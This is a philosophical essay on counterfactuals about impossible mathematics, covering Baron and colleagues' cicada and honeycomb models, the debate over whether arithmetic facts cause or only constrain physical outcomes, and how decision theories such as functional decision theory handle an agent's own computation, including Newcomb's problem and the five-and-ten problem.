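Without the two-year predator, only a three-year predator is left, and cycles of 14 and 16 years would be as good as cycles of 13 and 17. So in both cases, Cycles = 0 can mean only that the model no longer guarantees cycles of 13 and 17 years. Baron and colleagues say that the equations are extremely simplified, and this is one example.

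Setting Coprime to 0 raises a more serious difficulty. 13 and 17 are then still prime, and primes are still coprime with other numbers, yet 13 and 17 are not both coprime with 2 and 3. Altering multiplication avoided this kind of contradiction. An intervention leaves the contradiction in place, whereas the procedure for conditionals changes whatever consistency requires. The conflict does not show in the model because no equation tests whether the values are consistent. Halpern and Hitchcock advise against using logically related variables for this reason.

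The model also gets CF4 wrong. If 13 had the factors 19 and 23, it would not be prime, so Thirteen would be 0. Then Coprime and Cycles would also be 0, which makes CF4 true when it should be false. The natural fix is to replace Thirteen with separate variables for whether 2 is a factor of 13, whether 3 is, and so on. With those variables, CF1 is true and CF4 is false. The modeller doesn't need to specify a new multiplication table, only to determine from the ecology which factors matter to the cicadas.

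A second example, about honeybees, has only three variables. Hexagons is 1 if hexagons divide a surface into equal areas with the least total perimeter. Pressure is 1 if evolution favours bees that make the largest cells with the least wax. Comb is 1 if bees evolve to build hexagonal cells, and its equation is min(Hexagons, Pressure). Setting Hexagons to 0 gives Comb = 0, so the bees would not build hexagonal cells if the theorem about hexagons were false.

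Baron and colleagues suggest that the bees and the cicadas share a deeper mathematical cause, a "master handle". Both cases involve getting the most of something within a limit, as when a farmer wants the largest rectangular paddock that a fence of length c can enclose. The best shape is a square with sides c/4 and area c²/16, which can be found using Lagrange multipliers, a standard technique for such problems. They argue that if the mathematics of optimisation were different, both the honeycomb and the cicadas would change. But the technique works with quantities that vary smoothly, and the cicadas have only seven whole numbers to choose from. Changing Lagrange multipliers would not affect a comparison of those seven numbers, so the two explanations share a general idea more than a piece of mathematics.

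### Three consecutive numbers

Baron, Colyvan and Ripley (2020), in *A Counterfactual Approach to Explanation in Mathematics*, extend the approach to explanations of one mathematical fact by another. In their example, which Kasirzadeh discusses, the product of any three consecutive positive whole numbers is divisible by 6 because at least one of the three is even and exactly one is divisible by 3. The conditional to evaluate is that if three consecutive numbers did not always include an even one, their product would not always be divisible by 6.

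The proposal is to keep the facts on which the altered fact depends (the upstream facts) fixed as far as possible, and to let the facts that depend on it (the downstream facts) change. The numbers should also keep their intrinsic properties as far as possible, meaning roughly the properties that an exact duplicate would share. Kasirzadeh objects that nobody has said what a duplicate of a number would be.

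One exception makes a claim about all triples false, so Baron and colleagues suppose that none of 503, 504 and 505 is even. They keep the rule that a product of two numbers is even only if one of the two is. Then 503 × 504 is not even, and neither is 503 × 504 × 505. A number divisible by 6 has to be even, so the product of all three is not divisible by 6, and the conditional is true.

Kasirzadeh replies that 504 = 2 × 252 is plausibly an upstream fact. If 504 is not even, then neither is 2 × 252, and by the rule for products 2 itself is not divisible by 2. A different multiplication table avoids this absurdity, as with 13, but the changes spread too far. The actual product of the three numbers is 128,023,560, which is 2 × 64,011,780. For the product not to be even, it has to be a different number or that second equation has to fail. The equation has no obvious connection to 504, and it is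 hard to see why it should be downstream of whether 504 is even.

She also thinks that this example leaves no room to trace consequences, because the supposition that none of the three numbers is even leads directly to the conclusion. I think this objection is weaker, because a cause can have an effect with few steps in between, as when a dropped match starts a fire. The example instead lacks an independent reason to keep the rule about products while giving up the equations that make 504 even.

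Reutlinger, Colyvan and Krzyżanowska (2020), in *The Prospects for a Monist Theory of Non-causal Explanation*, apply the same idea to the intermediate-value theorem, which says that a continuous function on an interval takes every value between its values at the two ends. They require that the explanation imply the theorem and that the theorem would fail if the explaining facts were different. They say the theorem would not hold if continuity were defined in a non-standard way, and note that physicists might want another definition if space and time came in discrete steps. But a new definition only changes which functions we call continuous. The theorem still holds for the functions that fit the standard definition, so this supposition, unlike the one about 504, requires nothing impossible.

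### What such a conditional adds to an explanation

Kasirzadeh's remaining objection is that altering mathematics gives no explanatory benefit. If Suzy's throw explains why the bottle broke, we can explore other ways the scene might have gone and use what we learn to predict or control the outcome in similar cases, but nobody can control anything by making 13 composite. She suspects that Baron and colleagues chose ⊗ because it gives the answer they already wanted, and that another operation would have given the opposite answer. They have little defence against this charge because they begin by assuming which conditionals are true.

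Ordinary arithmetic also provides the useful information in CF1. A cicada with a 14-year cycle would meet two-year and seven-year predators whenever it emerged, and one with a 15-year cycle would meet three-year and five-year predators. Comparing these cycles with a 13-year one shows why a prime cycle is an advantage, without changing any number's factors. The same method works for three consecutive numbers. The product 503 × 505 × 507 contains no even number and is not divisible by 6, which shows why the even number matters.

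Fraser explains the cicadas' prime-numbered cycle without altering arithmetic. We already understand that predation and natural selection cause the cicadas to have a cycle that minimises overlap with shorter cycles. We know from number theory that a cycle does this exactly when it lasts a prime number of years, so the same causes gave the cicadas a prime cycle. The theorem helps us recognise those causes, and the explanation does not require the cicadas to depend on the number 13.

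Baron, one of the three original authors, also came to think that the conditionals are not enough. In *Counterfactual scheming* (2020), he argues that they fail to distinguish the explanatory uses of mathematics in science from the others. He adds a unification requirement, under which a conditional explains something only as an instance of a more general pattern. Povich criticises this remedy in *A Scheme Foiled* but assumes that some conditionals about impossible mathematics are true and others false.

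Mathematicians do sometimes gain something from supposing that a composite number is prime. A perfect number is one whose divisors, including itself, add up to twice the number, as 1 + 2 + 3 + 6 is twice 6. As Dittmer (2014), in *Spoof odd perfect numbers*, recounts, René Descartes showed in 1638 that

3² × 7² × 11² × 13² × 22021 = 198,585,576,189

would be an odd perfect number if 22021 were prime. The sum of the divisors of a product of powers of different primes is itself a product, in which each prime p contributes 1 + p and each square p² contributes 1 + p + p². Treating 22021 as prime, we get

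13 × 57 × 133 × 183 × 22022 = 397,171,152,378,

which is exactly twice the number. In fact 22021 is 19² × 61, so the number is not perfect.

Descartes could treat 22021 as prime without changing the multiplication table, because his calculation applies one formula and never uses the number's real factors. The result is not arbitrary, since most other numbers in place of 22021 would fail the test. According to Quanta Magazine's *Mathematicians Open a New Front on an Ancient Number Problem*, mathematicians study such "spoofs" because they have no real odd perfect numbers to examine. A spoof can show that a proof strategy will not work. For example, a proof that odd perfect numbers are impossible cannot rely only on the formula for the sum of divisors, because the same argument would rule out Descartes's example, which satisfies that formula.

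## Whether mathematical facts cause physical facts or only constrain them

Baron and colleagues traced the effects of altered arithmetic on cicadas without claiming that numbers cause anything. Others do claim this. In the usual example, a mother wants to share 23 strawberries equally among her three children without cutting any, but fails because 23 is not divisible by 3. Dickson (2021), in *Mathematical Causation*, argues that this arithmetical fact causes her failure. The philosopher Marc Lange, who made the example well known, thinks the fact limits what any cause could do.

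### The argument from strawberries and rivers

Many philosophers hold that numbers, if they exist, are outside space and time and have no effects. Paul Benacerraf objected in 1973 that this makes it hard to explain how anyone could know about them. A second objection is that the world would apparently be no different without them. Dickson hopes to answer both objections by showing that mathematical facts have effects.

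Dickson starts with a model of Suzy throwing a rock at a window. C is 1 if she throws, E is 1 if the window breaks, and the equation is E = C. Grounding, the relation between two facts when one holds in virtue of the other, can be modeled the same way. For example, the set whose only member is Socrates exists in virtue of Socrates existing. If C is 1 when Socrates exists and E is 1 when the set exists, the equation is again E = C. The philosopher Alastair Wilson concludes from such parallels that grounding is a kind of causation, which *Grounding is not Causation* rejects. Dickson doubts that Wilson is right about every case of grounding, but accepts that constraint is a kind of causation.

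Dickson's main parallel is a river that could run down either of two channels. It runs down B until a tree falls across B, and then cuts a new path through A. The tree causes the river to change course, and it also makes it impossible for water to flow through B. Dickson sees a single relation here under two descriptions, and finds the same relation in the strawberry case:

| River | Strawberries |
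|---|---|
| The tree falls | 23 is not divisible by 3 |
| Channel B is open | 23 objects can be split evenly among three people |
| Channel A is open | 23 objects can be split unevenly among three people |
| Water flows through B | Mother shares the strawberries evenly |
| Water flows through A | Mother shares them in some uneven way |

Here X, Even and Uneven stand for the first three variables. The published equations are Even = X − 1 and Uneven = Even + 1, so setting X to 0 makes Even −1, which is neither true nor false. Dickson presumably means Even = 1 − X and Uneven = 1 − Even. But these equations imply that if 23 were divisible by 3, nobody could split 23 objects unevenly. That is wrong, since 24 is divisible by 3 and Mother can still hand out 24 strawberries as 10, 8 and 6. Dropping the equation for Uneven fixes this without changing the main claim that Mother would have shared the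 strawberries evenly if 23 had been divisible by 3.

However, a matching equation is weak evidence of causation. For example, someone's weight in kilograms is about 0.4536 times their weight in pounds. This is an equation just like E = C, but weight in pounds does not cause weight in kilograms. The argument therefore depends on whether we can make sense of an intervention on X.

### What would count as an intervention on 23

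Dickson uses a definition by the philosopher James Woodward. A change I is an intervention on X with respect to an effect Y if it meets four conditions:

1. I causes X to have the value it has.
2. I alone fixes the value of X, cutting X off from its earlier causes.
3. I affects Y only through X.
4. I is independent of anything else that causes Y by a path that does not go through X.

This is more demanding than replacing an equation with a fixed value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Additional Recent Criticisms of the Interventionist Account* describes Alexander Reutlinger's rival proposal, in which one simply sets X to a value, by a small miracle if necessary. Such a miracle is a local breach of the laws of nature, so it could keep a tree from falling but could not make 23 divisible by 3.

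By Woodward's test, the number of strawberries is a cause of Mother's failure. If a neighbour gives her one more, she has 24 and succeeds, and the gift affects the outcome only through the number of strawberries. But the gift doesn't change the fact that 23 is not divisible by 3.

Nothing anyone could do would make 23 divisible by 3, so an intervention on that fact fails the first condition. Suppose we waive this condition and imagine that the change has happened. Mother deals the 23 strawberries to her three children one at a time, and after seven rounds she has two left. If the imagined change leaves the dealing as it was, two strawberries are still left over and the outcome is the same. If it includes a change in the dealing, such as an extra strawberry appearing in the last round, it affects the outcome directly and breaks the third condition. Dickson could reply that the dealing changes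 because the arithmetic did, but this reply assumes the dependence that the test was supposed to establish.

Dickson applies the third condition strictly in the case of Socrates and the set whose only member is Socrates. If the set had not existed, Socrates would not have existed either, yet the set does not ground Socrates. According to Dickson, this is because the only way to get rid of the set is to get rid of Socrates. One can conceive of Socrates in a world without sets, but not of the set without its member. The strawberry case has no such asymmetry. It is as hard to conceive of 23 being divisible by 3 while 23 objects cannot be split evenly into three as it is to conceive of the reverse.

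Dickson also considers the objection that a change to arithmetic would spread so far that nobody could say what else would be true. Dickson replies, drawing on a talk by Lange, that ordinary suppositions spread too. If Julius Caesar were alive today, he might have travelled through time, or he might have been born in 2007, in which case it is doubtful that he would be Caesar. This is a fair point about how far changes spread, but once we choose one of these stories about Caesar, we can work out some of what follows from it. With the strawberries, we have to stipulate how the dealing would end, which is what we wanted to find out.

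Dickson's position also needs some conditionals about impossible arithmetic to be true and others false. Wilson (2016) argues that anyone who takes grounding seriously needs this too, and suggests that some scepticism about grounding comes from scepticism about such conditionals.

### Lange's case for constraint

Lange (2013), in *What Makes a Scientific Explanation Distinctively Mathematical?*, agrees that the numbers of strawberries and children are causes of Mother's failure. She would have succeeded with 24 strawberries, or with 22 strawberries and two children. But he thinks the explanation works by showing that her success was impossible in a stronger sense than any law of nature could make it, not by citing causes.

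"Stronger" here means that mathematical facts would hold even if the laws of physics were different. If gravity weakened with the cube of distance instead of the square, planets would eventually hit the sun or escape from it, but 23 would still not be divisible by 3. Lange adds that arithmetic applies even where nothing acts on anything else. For example, 23 spots of light on a wall cannot form three equal groups, although no spot affects another. On his account, mathematical facts belong to "the framework that any possible causal structure must inhabit".

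His most developed example is a double pendulum, which is one pendulum hanging from the weight of another. Two angles fix its position. Each angle runs round a full circle, so the possible positions form a torus, the surface of a ring. We can picture the potential energy at each position as a height above this surface. The pendulum is in equilibrium wherever the resulting landscape is level, which happens at a valley, a peak or a saddle. A theorem of topology says that on a torus

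valleys − saddles + peaks = 0.

The landscape has at least one valley and one peak, so it must have at least two saddles, which makes at least four equilibria. For a simple double pendulum under gravity, these are the positions in which each part points straight up or straight down. One can also find them by calculating the forces, but one has to redo that calculation for a pendulum with springs or uneven weights. Lange applies the topological argument to all of these pendulums. The argument uses Newton's second law to identify equilibrium with zero net force, but Lange replies that this law governs every possible force and so is also part of the framework.

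Jha, Campbell and colleagues (2024), in *Are Mathematical Explanations Causal Explanations in Disguise?*, report a mistake in this example, which they had described in an earlier paper. The theorem holds only if the energy function is well behaved at its level points, and some double pendulums have fewer than four equilibria. Whether the theorem applies to a given pendulum depends on the forces acting on it. This weakens Lange's claim that the forces do not matter, but it does not affect the strawberry example, which relies on a theorem without exceptions.

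A causal model can represent Lange's view without a variable for the mathematical fact. Let N be the number of strawberries, K the number of children, and F a variable that is 1 if Mother can share equally. The equation sets F to 1 exactly when K divides N. We can intervene on N and K, while the arithmetic is built into the equation. With this model we can explain Mother's failure, and predict what would help her, without supposing that 23 is divisible by 3. This does not prove Lange right, because a modeller can always turn part of an equation into a further variable, as Halpern and Pass pointed out.

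### Causal models with non-causal relations

Beckers, Halpern and Hitchcock (2023), in *Causal Models with Constraints*, show how to include both causal relations and constraints in one model. Besides the equations, the model has a constraint, which is a set of permitted combinations of values. Some variables may have no equation, so only the constraint limits their values.

The main example is total cholesterol, which is the sum of three kinds, HDL, LDL and VLDL. LDL builds up plaque in the arteries and HDL helps to clear it. VLDL has little direct effect on the arteries, but it raises triglycerides, which are harmful. In the model, diet determines the level of each kind, and these levels determine the amount of plaque. The total has no equation, because it is not an effect of its parts. An ordinary causal model would let someone set all four levels independently, even to values where the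 total does not equal the sum of the three kinds.

In the new models, a claim about an intervention is true if it holds in every permitted state that satisfies the remaining equations. Suppose a patient has an HDL level of 50, an LDL level of 120 and a VLDL level of 30, for a total of 200. If we set the total to 220 and change nothing else, there is no solution, because the patient's diet still produces parts that add up to 200. Every claim about this intervention is then vacuously true. To get a useful answer, we have to disconnect at least one of the parts, which means deleting its equation so that it can adjust:

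| Disconnected | HDL | LDL | VLDL | Plaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | no solution | no solution | no solution | no answer |
| LDL | 50 | 140 | 30 | more |
| HDL | 70 | 120 | 30 | less |
| VLDL | 50 | 120 | 50 | more |
| all three | any | any | any | depends on how the parts make up 220 |

"Raise total cholesterol to 220" is therefore ambiguous, and *Well Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* concludes that total cholesterol is not a suitable cause in a study of this kind.

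The constraint can also be purely mathematical. Beckers and colleagues describe a point in the plane by its coordinates x and y and also by its distance and direction from the origin. Take the point (3, 4), at distance 5, and set x to 6. If y stays the same, the point moves to (6, 4). If the direction stays the same, it moves to (6, 8). If the distance stays at 5, there is no solution. The intervention moves the point, and Pythagoras' theorem limits where it can go. This is very close to Lange's account.

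### Whether P, R and S are proper variables

The variables for 4373 were P (odd prime), R (remainder 1 when divided by 4), S (sum of two squares) and D (equal to 62² + 23²). Whether we can intervene on them depends on how much arithmetic we include in the constraint.

If we put in all of it, the only permitted combination has all four variables equal to 1. Setting P to 0 then has no solution, even if we disconnect the other variables. "If P were 0, S would be 0" and "If P were 0, S would be 1" are both vacuously true, so P = 1 counts as a cause of every fact in the model, as it does when all possible worlds obey arithmetic. If the definition of cause also requires that setting P to 0 have a solution, P = 1 causes nothing.

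Woodward's work leads to a similar result. In *The Problem of Variable Choice*, Woodward (2015) argues that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis. One rule he has proposed, independent fixability, requires that the variables can be set to any combination of their individually possible values. Total cholesterol and its three parts break this rule. P, R, S and D satisfy it, but only because each has a single possible value.

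Woodward allows exceptions for variables with non-causal relations. In *Interventionism and Causal Exclusion*, Woodward (2011) considers the argument that mental states cannot cause anything because the underlying brain states already cause every effect attributed to mental states. He replies that this argument makes mistaken assumptions about what to hold fixed. A similar exception would let D and S appear in the same model, since nobody would have to set D to 1 while holding S at 0. But it would not give P a second possible value.

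Alternatively, the constraint can include only what a particular agent can see immediately. The agent sees that D = 1 and S = 0 cannot go together, but has not checked whether 4373 is prime. P, R and S can then each be 0 or 1, and one can intervene on them. Halpern's models work this way. The extra values reflect the agent's ignorance, not ways 4373 could have been different.

We then have to decide whether Fermat's theorem should be an equation or part of the constraint. As a constraint, it excludes every combination in which P is 1 and S differs from R. Leave D out, let the context set P and R to 1, and give S no equation. Three interventions show what happens:

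- Setting R to 0 makes S equal to 0, just as it does with an equation.
- Setting P to 0 leaves S free to be 0 or 1, because the theorem does not cover composite numbers. Halpern needed two models, M₁ and M₂, to represent this.
- Setting S to 0 has no solution until we disconnect P or R. If we disconnect P, 4373 becomes composite. If we disconnect R, its remainder changes.

With an equation for S, setting S to 0 would leave P and R unchanged. With the constraint, changes can go in either direction, depending on what we disconnect. A modeller who writes Fermat's theorem as an equation has therefore already chosen to treat the remainder as something like a cause.

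### Two kinds of sceptic

Jha and colleagues doubt that Lange's examples are special. They start with the question of why 23 divided by 3 is 7.66… and rephrase it step by step. They ask why the answer is not a whole number, why 23 is not evenly divisible by 3, why nobody can divide 23 objects into three equal collections of whole objects, and finally why nobody can share 23 strawberries equally among three children. The first three questions are pure arithmetic, and the last two apply the same arithmetic to objects.

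They argue that if attaching objects is enough to produce a distinctively mathematical explanation, then almost any use of mathematics can become one. The strength of the electric field at a distance r from a long, evenly charged wire is 2λ/r, where λ is the charge per unit length. The 2 comes from integrating cos θ from −π/2 to π/2. Lange regards this as an ordinary causal explanation, but if the question already includes all the physics, only the integral is left to explain.

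Craver and Povich (2017), in *The Directionality of Distinctively Mathematical Explanations*, raise a similar problem about a flagpole's shadow. If the question already includes the height of the pole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, only trigonometry is left to cite in the answer. According to Jha and colleagues, Lange roughly agreed that the answer to this expanded question is distinctively mathematical. They present him with a dilemma: either such explanations are everywhere and teach us nothing special, or there are none.

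They also argue that the strawberry explanation has hidden causal assumptions, namely that strawberries keep their mass and stay separate when someone hands them out, whereas 23 drops of water might merge. Lange had already granted that such facts are matters of natural law, but he treats them as part of the question, since an attempt in which a strawberry vanished halfway through would not count as sharing 23 strawberries. In *Defending “Distinctively Mathematical” Scientific Explanations*, Lange (2025) rejects the whole critique. He denies that his classification is inconsistent, that it makes these explanations too common or too insubstantial to be interesting, and that he manipulates what is to be explained.

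Jha and colleagues are right that arithmetic alone implies nothing about strawberries. This is a bigger problem for Dickson than for Lange, because the causes Jha and colleagues identify are physical facts, such as the strawberries staying whole, and the indivisibility of 23 is not among them. Lange needs to claim only that, given those physical facts, no way of handing out the strawberries will succeed. Jha and colleagues do not dispute this, although they think it is merely arithmetic stated in physical terms.

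The philosopher Jaakko Kuorikoski takes a more radical position in *There Are No Mathematical Explanations* (2021). He starts from the common view that explaining something means showing what it objectively depends on. For a physical fact to depend on a mathematical one, conditionals about what would happen if the mathematics were different would have to be true, and Kuorikoski sees nothing that could make them true. If mathematical objects are real, it is mysterious how anything depends on them and how we could find out. If they are not, it is unclear how the dependence could be a feature of the world.

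In his view, apparent mathematical explanations are either very abstract descriptions of a mechanism or new ways of conceiving what we wanted to explain. The mathematics gives us "formal understanding", a better grasp of our own tools of reasoning. It lets us answer what-if questions about those tools, such as what follows if we drop an assumption from a proof. Povich replies with a conventionalist account, on which mathematical truths depend on conventions, and argues that it seems to avoid the objection. This account would not help Dickson much, since no change of convention would let Mother share her 23 strawberries evenly.

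Kuorikoski's argument applies to Dickson and to Baron and colleagues, who all rely on such conditionals. It less clearly refutes Lange, who explains Mother's failure by showing that it was necessary. Lange can say why she had to fail without saying what would have happened if 23 had been divisible by 3. Kuorikoski would presumably answer that showing that something is necessary does not show what it depends on.

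### A test that does not assume the answer

The two sides disagree about whether it makes sense to change a mathematical fact, so a fair test should not begin by doing so. *Classifying Dependencies* suggests looking at the principles that connect the two facts. Laws of nature connect Suzy's throw to the broken window, while a principle about sets connects Socrates to his set. The strawberry case resembles the Socrates case, because its connecting principle is about counting and is not a law of nature. But someone who agrees with Wilson can accept this classification and still call both kinds of dependence causation.

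Another possible test is whether anything could interrupt the connection while the first fact stays the same. Someone could catch Suzy's rock in mid-air, or dig a ditch around the fallen tree so that water reaches channel B again. But nothing could change a person's weight in kilograms while their weight in pounds stays the same. Nor could anything let Mother share exactly 23 whole strawberries equally among three children. If she bought another strawberry or cut two of them up, she would no longer be sharing 23 whole strawberries. This test therefore classifies Dickson's two cases differently, with the tree as a cause and the indivisibility of 23 by three as a constraint.

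The test requires no conditionals about impossible arithmetic and does not depend on whether numbers exist. It is harder to apply to a basic physical cause that acts directly, because we would have to imagine a different law of nature, which is coherent only if the laws could have been different. Lange assumes that they could, but he notes that some philosophers consider them as necessary as mathematics. For those philosophers, the test would not separate the most basic causes from constraints.

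The result fits one of the main reasons Fraser gives for wanting to know about causes, which is to control our surroundings. Because the number of strawberries matters, Mother can make a difference by buying one more. She can use the arithmetic to work out how many to buy, but she cannot change the arithmetic. The result also weakens Dickson's answer to Benacerraf. We can learn the temperature from a thermometer because its reading would have been different if the temperature had been different. If 23 could not have been divisible by 3, we cannot learn of its indivisibility in this way, even if we decide to call it a cause.

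## Agents that intervene on the output of their own computation

An agent seems to settle some mathematical facts by deciding, unlike Mother, who cannot change the fact that 3 does not divide 23. Suppose a program takes a description of a choice as input and returns one of the options. Its output on a given input is a mathematical fact, like the product of two numbers. If the program is the agent's own decision procedure, the agent does not know this fact until it has decided.

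To decide, an agent has to compare what would happen if its decision procedure returned each option, although only one of these outputs is mathematically possible. Some decision theorists therefore give the agent a causal model with a variable for the procedure's output and let it intervene on that variable. An ordinary causal model would have a variable for the physical action instead. The choice of variable affects the agent's decision when something else also depends on the procedure's output, such as a prediction of what the agent will do.

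### Two calculators

Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, introduces variables for mathematical facts with an example of two calculators, one in Mongolia and one on Neptune. Both are about to compute 678 × 987, and they are too far apart for a signal to pass between them in time. An observer has inspected every transistor and knows that both calculators work, but has not done the multiplication. A trustworthy source says that the answer is either 669,186 or 669,168.

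The observer gives each answer a probability of 1/2 on each screen. If the screens were independent, the probability that Mongolia shows 669,186 and Neptune shows 669,168 would be 1/4. But the observer should not pay even ten cents for a bet that wins $100 if the screens show those two numbers.

In a causal model, two correlated variables that do not affect each other must have a common cause, and the correlation disappears once we know enough about that cause. The factory that made both calculators cannot fully explain the correlation between their screens, because the observer already knows everything about how the calculators start out and still expects the screens to agree. Yudkowsky therefore adds a variable for the result of 678 × 987, with an arrow to each screen. Setting this variable to 669,168 changes both screens, even though the product is really 669,186, while painting a different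 number on the Mongolian screen has no effect on the one on Neptune.

The variable for the product of two numbers represents the observer's uncertainty, which follows the same rules of dependence and independence as uncertainty about causes. Yudkowsky does not claim that the product itself acts on the electronics. A logically omniscient observer would not need the variable. For any other observer, setting it to the wrong value describes what Yudkowsky, following the older literature, calls an impossible possible world.

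### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case in which an agent's payoff depends on a prediction of its choice, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected the agent to take only box B, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and has already left. The agent can take only box B ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

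Under causal decision theory, an agent chooses the action with the best effects. Under functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, developed from the earlier proposal, it chooses the best output for its decision procedure. The graphs have the same shape:

- Causal: disposition → act → payoff, and disposition → prediction → box B → payoff. The agent intervenes on the act.
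- Functional: output → act → payoff, and output → prediction → box B → payoff. The agent intervenes on the output.

An intervention on the act removes the arrow from the disposition to the act, so it leaves the prediction and the contents of box B unchanged. If p is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p and two-boxing has an expected value of $1,000,000p + $1,000, so two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever p is.

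Now let F be what the agent's procedure returns, given the agent's model and observations, and let V be the payoff. The functional rule is to return the option a for which the expected value of V after the intervention F ← a is highest. This intervention changes both the act and the prediction, and the two still match with probability 0.99:

- One-boxing: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = $11,000

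The agent takes only box B. It would do the same with a much less accurate predictor, because one-boxing has the higher value whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05 per cent of the time.

A causal decision theorist who expects to two-box will set p to 0.01, which makes two-boxing worth $11,000 and one-boxing worth $10,000. Two-boxing then has the same value under both theories. They differ only on one-boxing, the option the causal decision theorist does not take, which is worth $10,000 on one graph and $990,000 on the other.

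Evidential decision theory, in which an agent picks the action that would be the best news, also gives $990,000 and $11,000, using ordinary conditional probabilities. The two theories differ in another standard case, in which a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent refrains because smoking would be a sign of the lesion, but a functional agent who enjoys smoking smokes. The lesion does not compute or model the agent's procedure, so the graph has no arrow from F to the lesion. Yudkowsky and Soares call the relevant relation "subjunctive dependence", which holds between two calculators working on the same sum but not between two that just happen to be pink.

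Yudkowsky also argues that the causal graph misdescribes the situation. Suppose the predictor runs an exact copy of the agent. A causal decision theorist who varies the act while holding the prediction fixed is imagining that one computation has two different results. This is as plainly inconsistent as the same multiplication giving different answers in Mongolia and on Neptune. An agent using functional decision theory also imagines impossible worlds, but it does not yet know which of them are impossible.

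Schwarz (2018) replies in *On Functional Decision Theory* that when causal decision theorists ask what would happen if the agent took one box, they imagine the agent's procedure itself returning one-boxing. Its output still differs from the copy's, but this is possible if the agent in the imagined case runs a slightly different procedure from the one the predictor copied.

### Which other facts change with the output

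The $990,000 depends on the arrow from F to the prediction, and nobody has a general rule for drawing such arrows. Yudkowsky and Soares first state their theory with an operator that would adjust the agent's probabilities to the case where a given mathematical sentence is true. They admit that they cannot define this operator, and instead require that someone give the agent a correct graph. Pearl worked out how to infer a causal graph from observation and experiment, but Yudkowsky and Soares know of no similar method for subjunctive dependence. They call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

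The calculators show why it is hard. Suppose that the one on Neptune uses a shortcut, and finds the answer by subtracting 678 × 13 from 678 × 1,000:

678,000 − 8,814 = 669,186.

Setting 678 × 987 to 669,168 does not change the screen on Neptune if we alter only that product and keep the rest of the multiplication table. This breaks the distributive law, which lets us split a product into parts, much as altering 2 × 6 broke associativity in Baron and colleagues' example. To change the screen, we also have to alter 678 × 13 or the subtraction, and then every other calculation that uses the altered step.

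A predictor would probably use shortcuts too. Yudkowsky compares this to the story of the mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss, who as a schoolboy found the sum of the numbers from 1 to 100 without adding them one by one. Yudkowsky proposes using a single variable for two computations if they provably give the same answer. This covers both Gauss and the calculator on Neptune, but the rule is too broad. Any two theorems of arithmetic provably have the same truth value, so an agent with enough proofs would have to use one variable for "my procedure returns one-boxing" and "4373 is prime". The rule makes sense only when the agent can see that two results agree before it knows what they are.

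For a predictor who is sometimes wrong, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, because changing the computation would change the prediction but not the other way round. He calls this reasoning somewhat ad hoc and suspects that causal graphs do not suit mathematics. Learning that the first event in a causal chain happened usually leaves some doubt about the last, whereas learning that the first statement in a chain of implications is true settles the last at once.

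Schwarz doubts that anyone knows how to suppose a mathematical falsehood in the way the theory requires. In a proof by contradiction, mathematicians suppose a falsehood, such as that there is a largest prime, and accept whatever follows. But everything follows from a mathematical falsehood. If an agent's procedure in fact returns one-boxing, then supposing in this way that it returns two-boxing implies that box B is empty, and also that it contains a million dollars and a round square.

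A related problem concerns the agent's probabilities. An agent that supposes its procedure returns something else is presumably still certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic, which imply that the supposition is false. Its probabilities then break the usual laws of probability. Impossible worlds can accommodate such probabilities, as they did for agents who have not finished a calculation. But Yudkowsky and Soares also rely on a theorem by the philosopher James Joyce to justify maximising expected value, and Schwarz points out that the theorem assumes the usual laws.

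Schwarz also asks what happens to the procedure's outputs on other problems. If they may change along with the output on this one, an agent could choose an option here because of the advantages of a different choice on another problem.

Yudkowsky and Soares consider the difficulty technical rather than philosophical. They note that mathematicians reason comfortably about what follows if an unproved conjecture is false, and that their agents need to answer only a narrow range of questions, mostly about predictors. The comparison is weak, because mathematicians who reason this way are preparing to learn that the conjecture is false, not intervening to make it false.

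Schwarz suggests that the agent can avoid supposing a mathematical falsehood by supposing "I am the kind of agent who one-boxes in this problem", which is true of some possible agents. This seems enough for Newcomb's problem, at least if the predictor studied the agent beforehand, because the predictor would have found something different in a different kind of agent. The mathematical variable is needed when no causal history connects the two computations. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine calculators that humans and aliens build independently on opposite sides of the universe. Only a change to the sum itself would affect both calculators, because the alien one would be the same even if ours had been of another kind.

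### The five-and-ten problem

An agent might try to prove what each option leads to instead of using a graph. Demski and Garrabrant show that this can fail even in a choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill. Let A be the amount that the agent's program returns and U the amount that the agent receives. The rest of the world is a one-line program that sets U equal to A, and the agent knows the code of both programs.

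The agent's program searches at length for proofs of sentences of the form "if A = 5 then U = x, and if A = 10 then U = y", where x and y can be 0, 5 or 10. If it finds one where x is greater than y, it returns 5. Otherwise it returns 10. If the search is long enough, the program finds such a proof and returns 5, although one would expect it to find none and return 10.

The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. If a formal system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P. Let P be the sentence "if A = 5 then U = 5, and if A = 10 then U = 0".

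1. Suppose P is provable. The search then finds a proof of it, and since 5 is greater than 0, the program returns 5.
2. So A = 5 and U = 5, which makes the first half of P true.
3. "A = 10" is false. In formal logic, "if … then" is true whenever its first part is false, so the second half of P is true too.
4. P is therefore true if it is provable, and the agent's formal system can prove this by going through steps 1 to 3.
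5. By Löb's theorem, the system can prove P. The search finds the proof, and the agent takes the $5.

The agent has made no logical mistake, but "If A = 10 then U = 0" is true only because the agent does not take the $10. A causal model avoids this problem because its equation is U = A, so the intervention A ← 10 gives U = 10 whatever the agent actually does. But someone has to supply the equation. Demski and Garrabrant point out that whoever writes down a decision problem has already solved most of the problem by separating the agent from the rest of the world, and that an agent inside the world cannot simply observe where that boundary is.

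One of several proposed repairs is for the agent to search for the shortest proofs first and take whichever option the first proof favours. This works for the one-line world, where the honest proof is very short. But if a more complicated program with the same results replaces the one-line world, the honest proof gets longer but the misleading one hardly does, so the agent finds the misleading one first.

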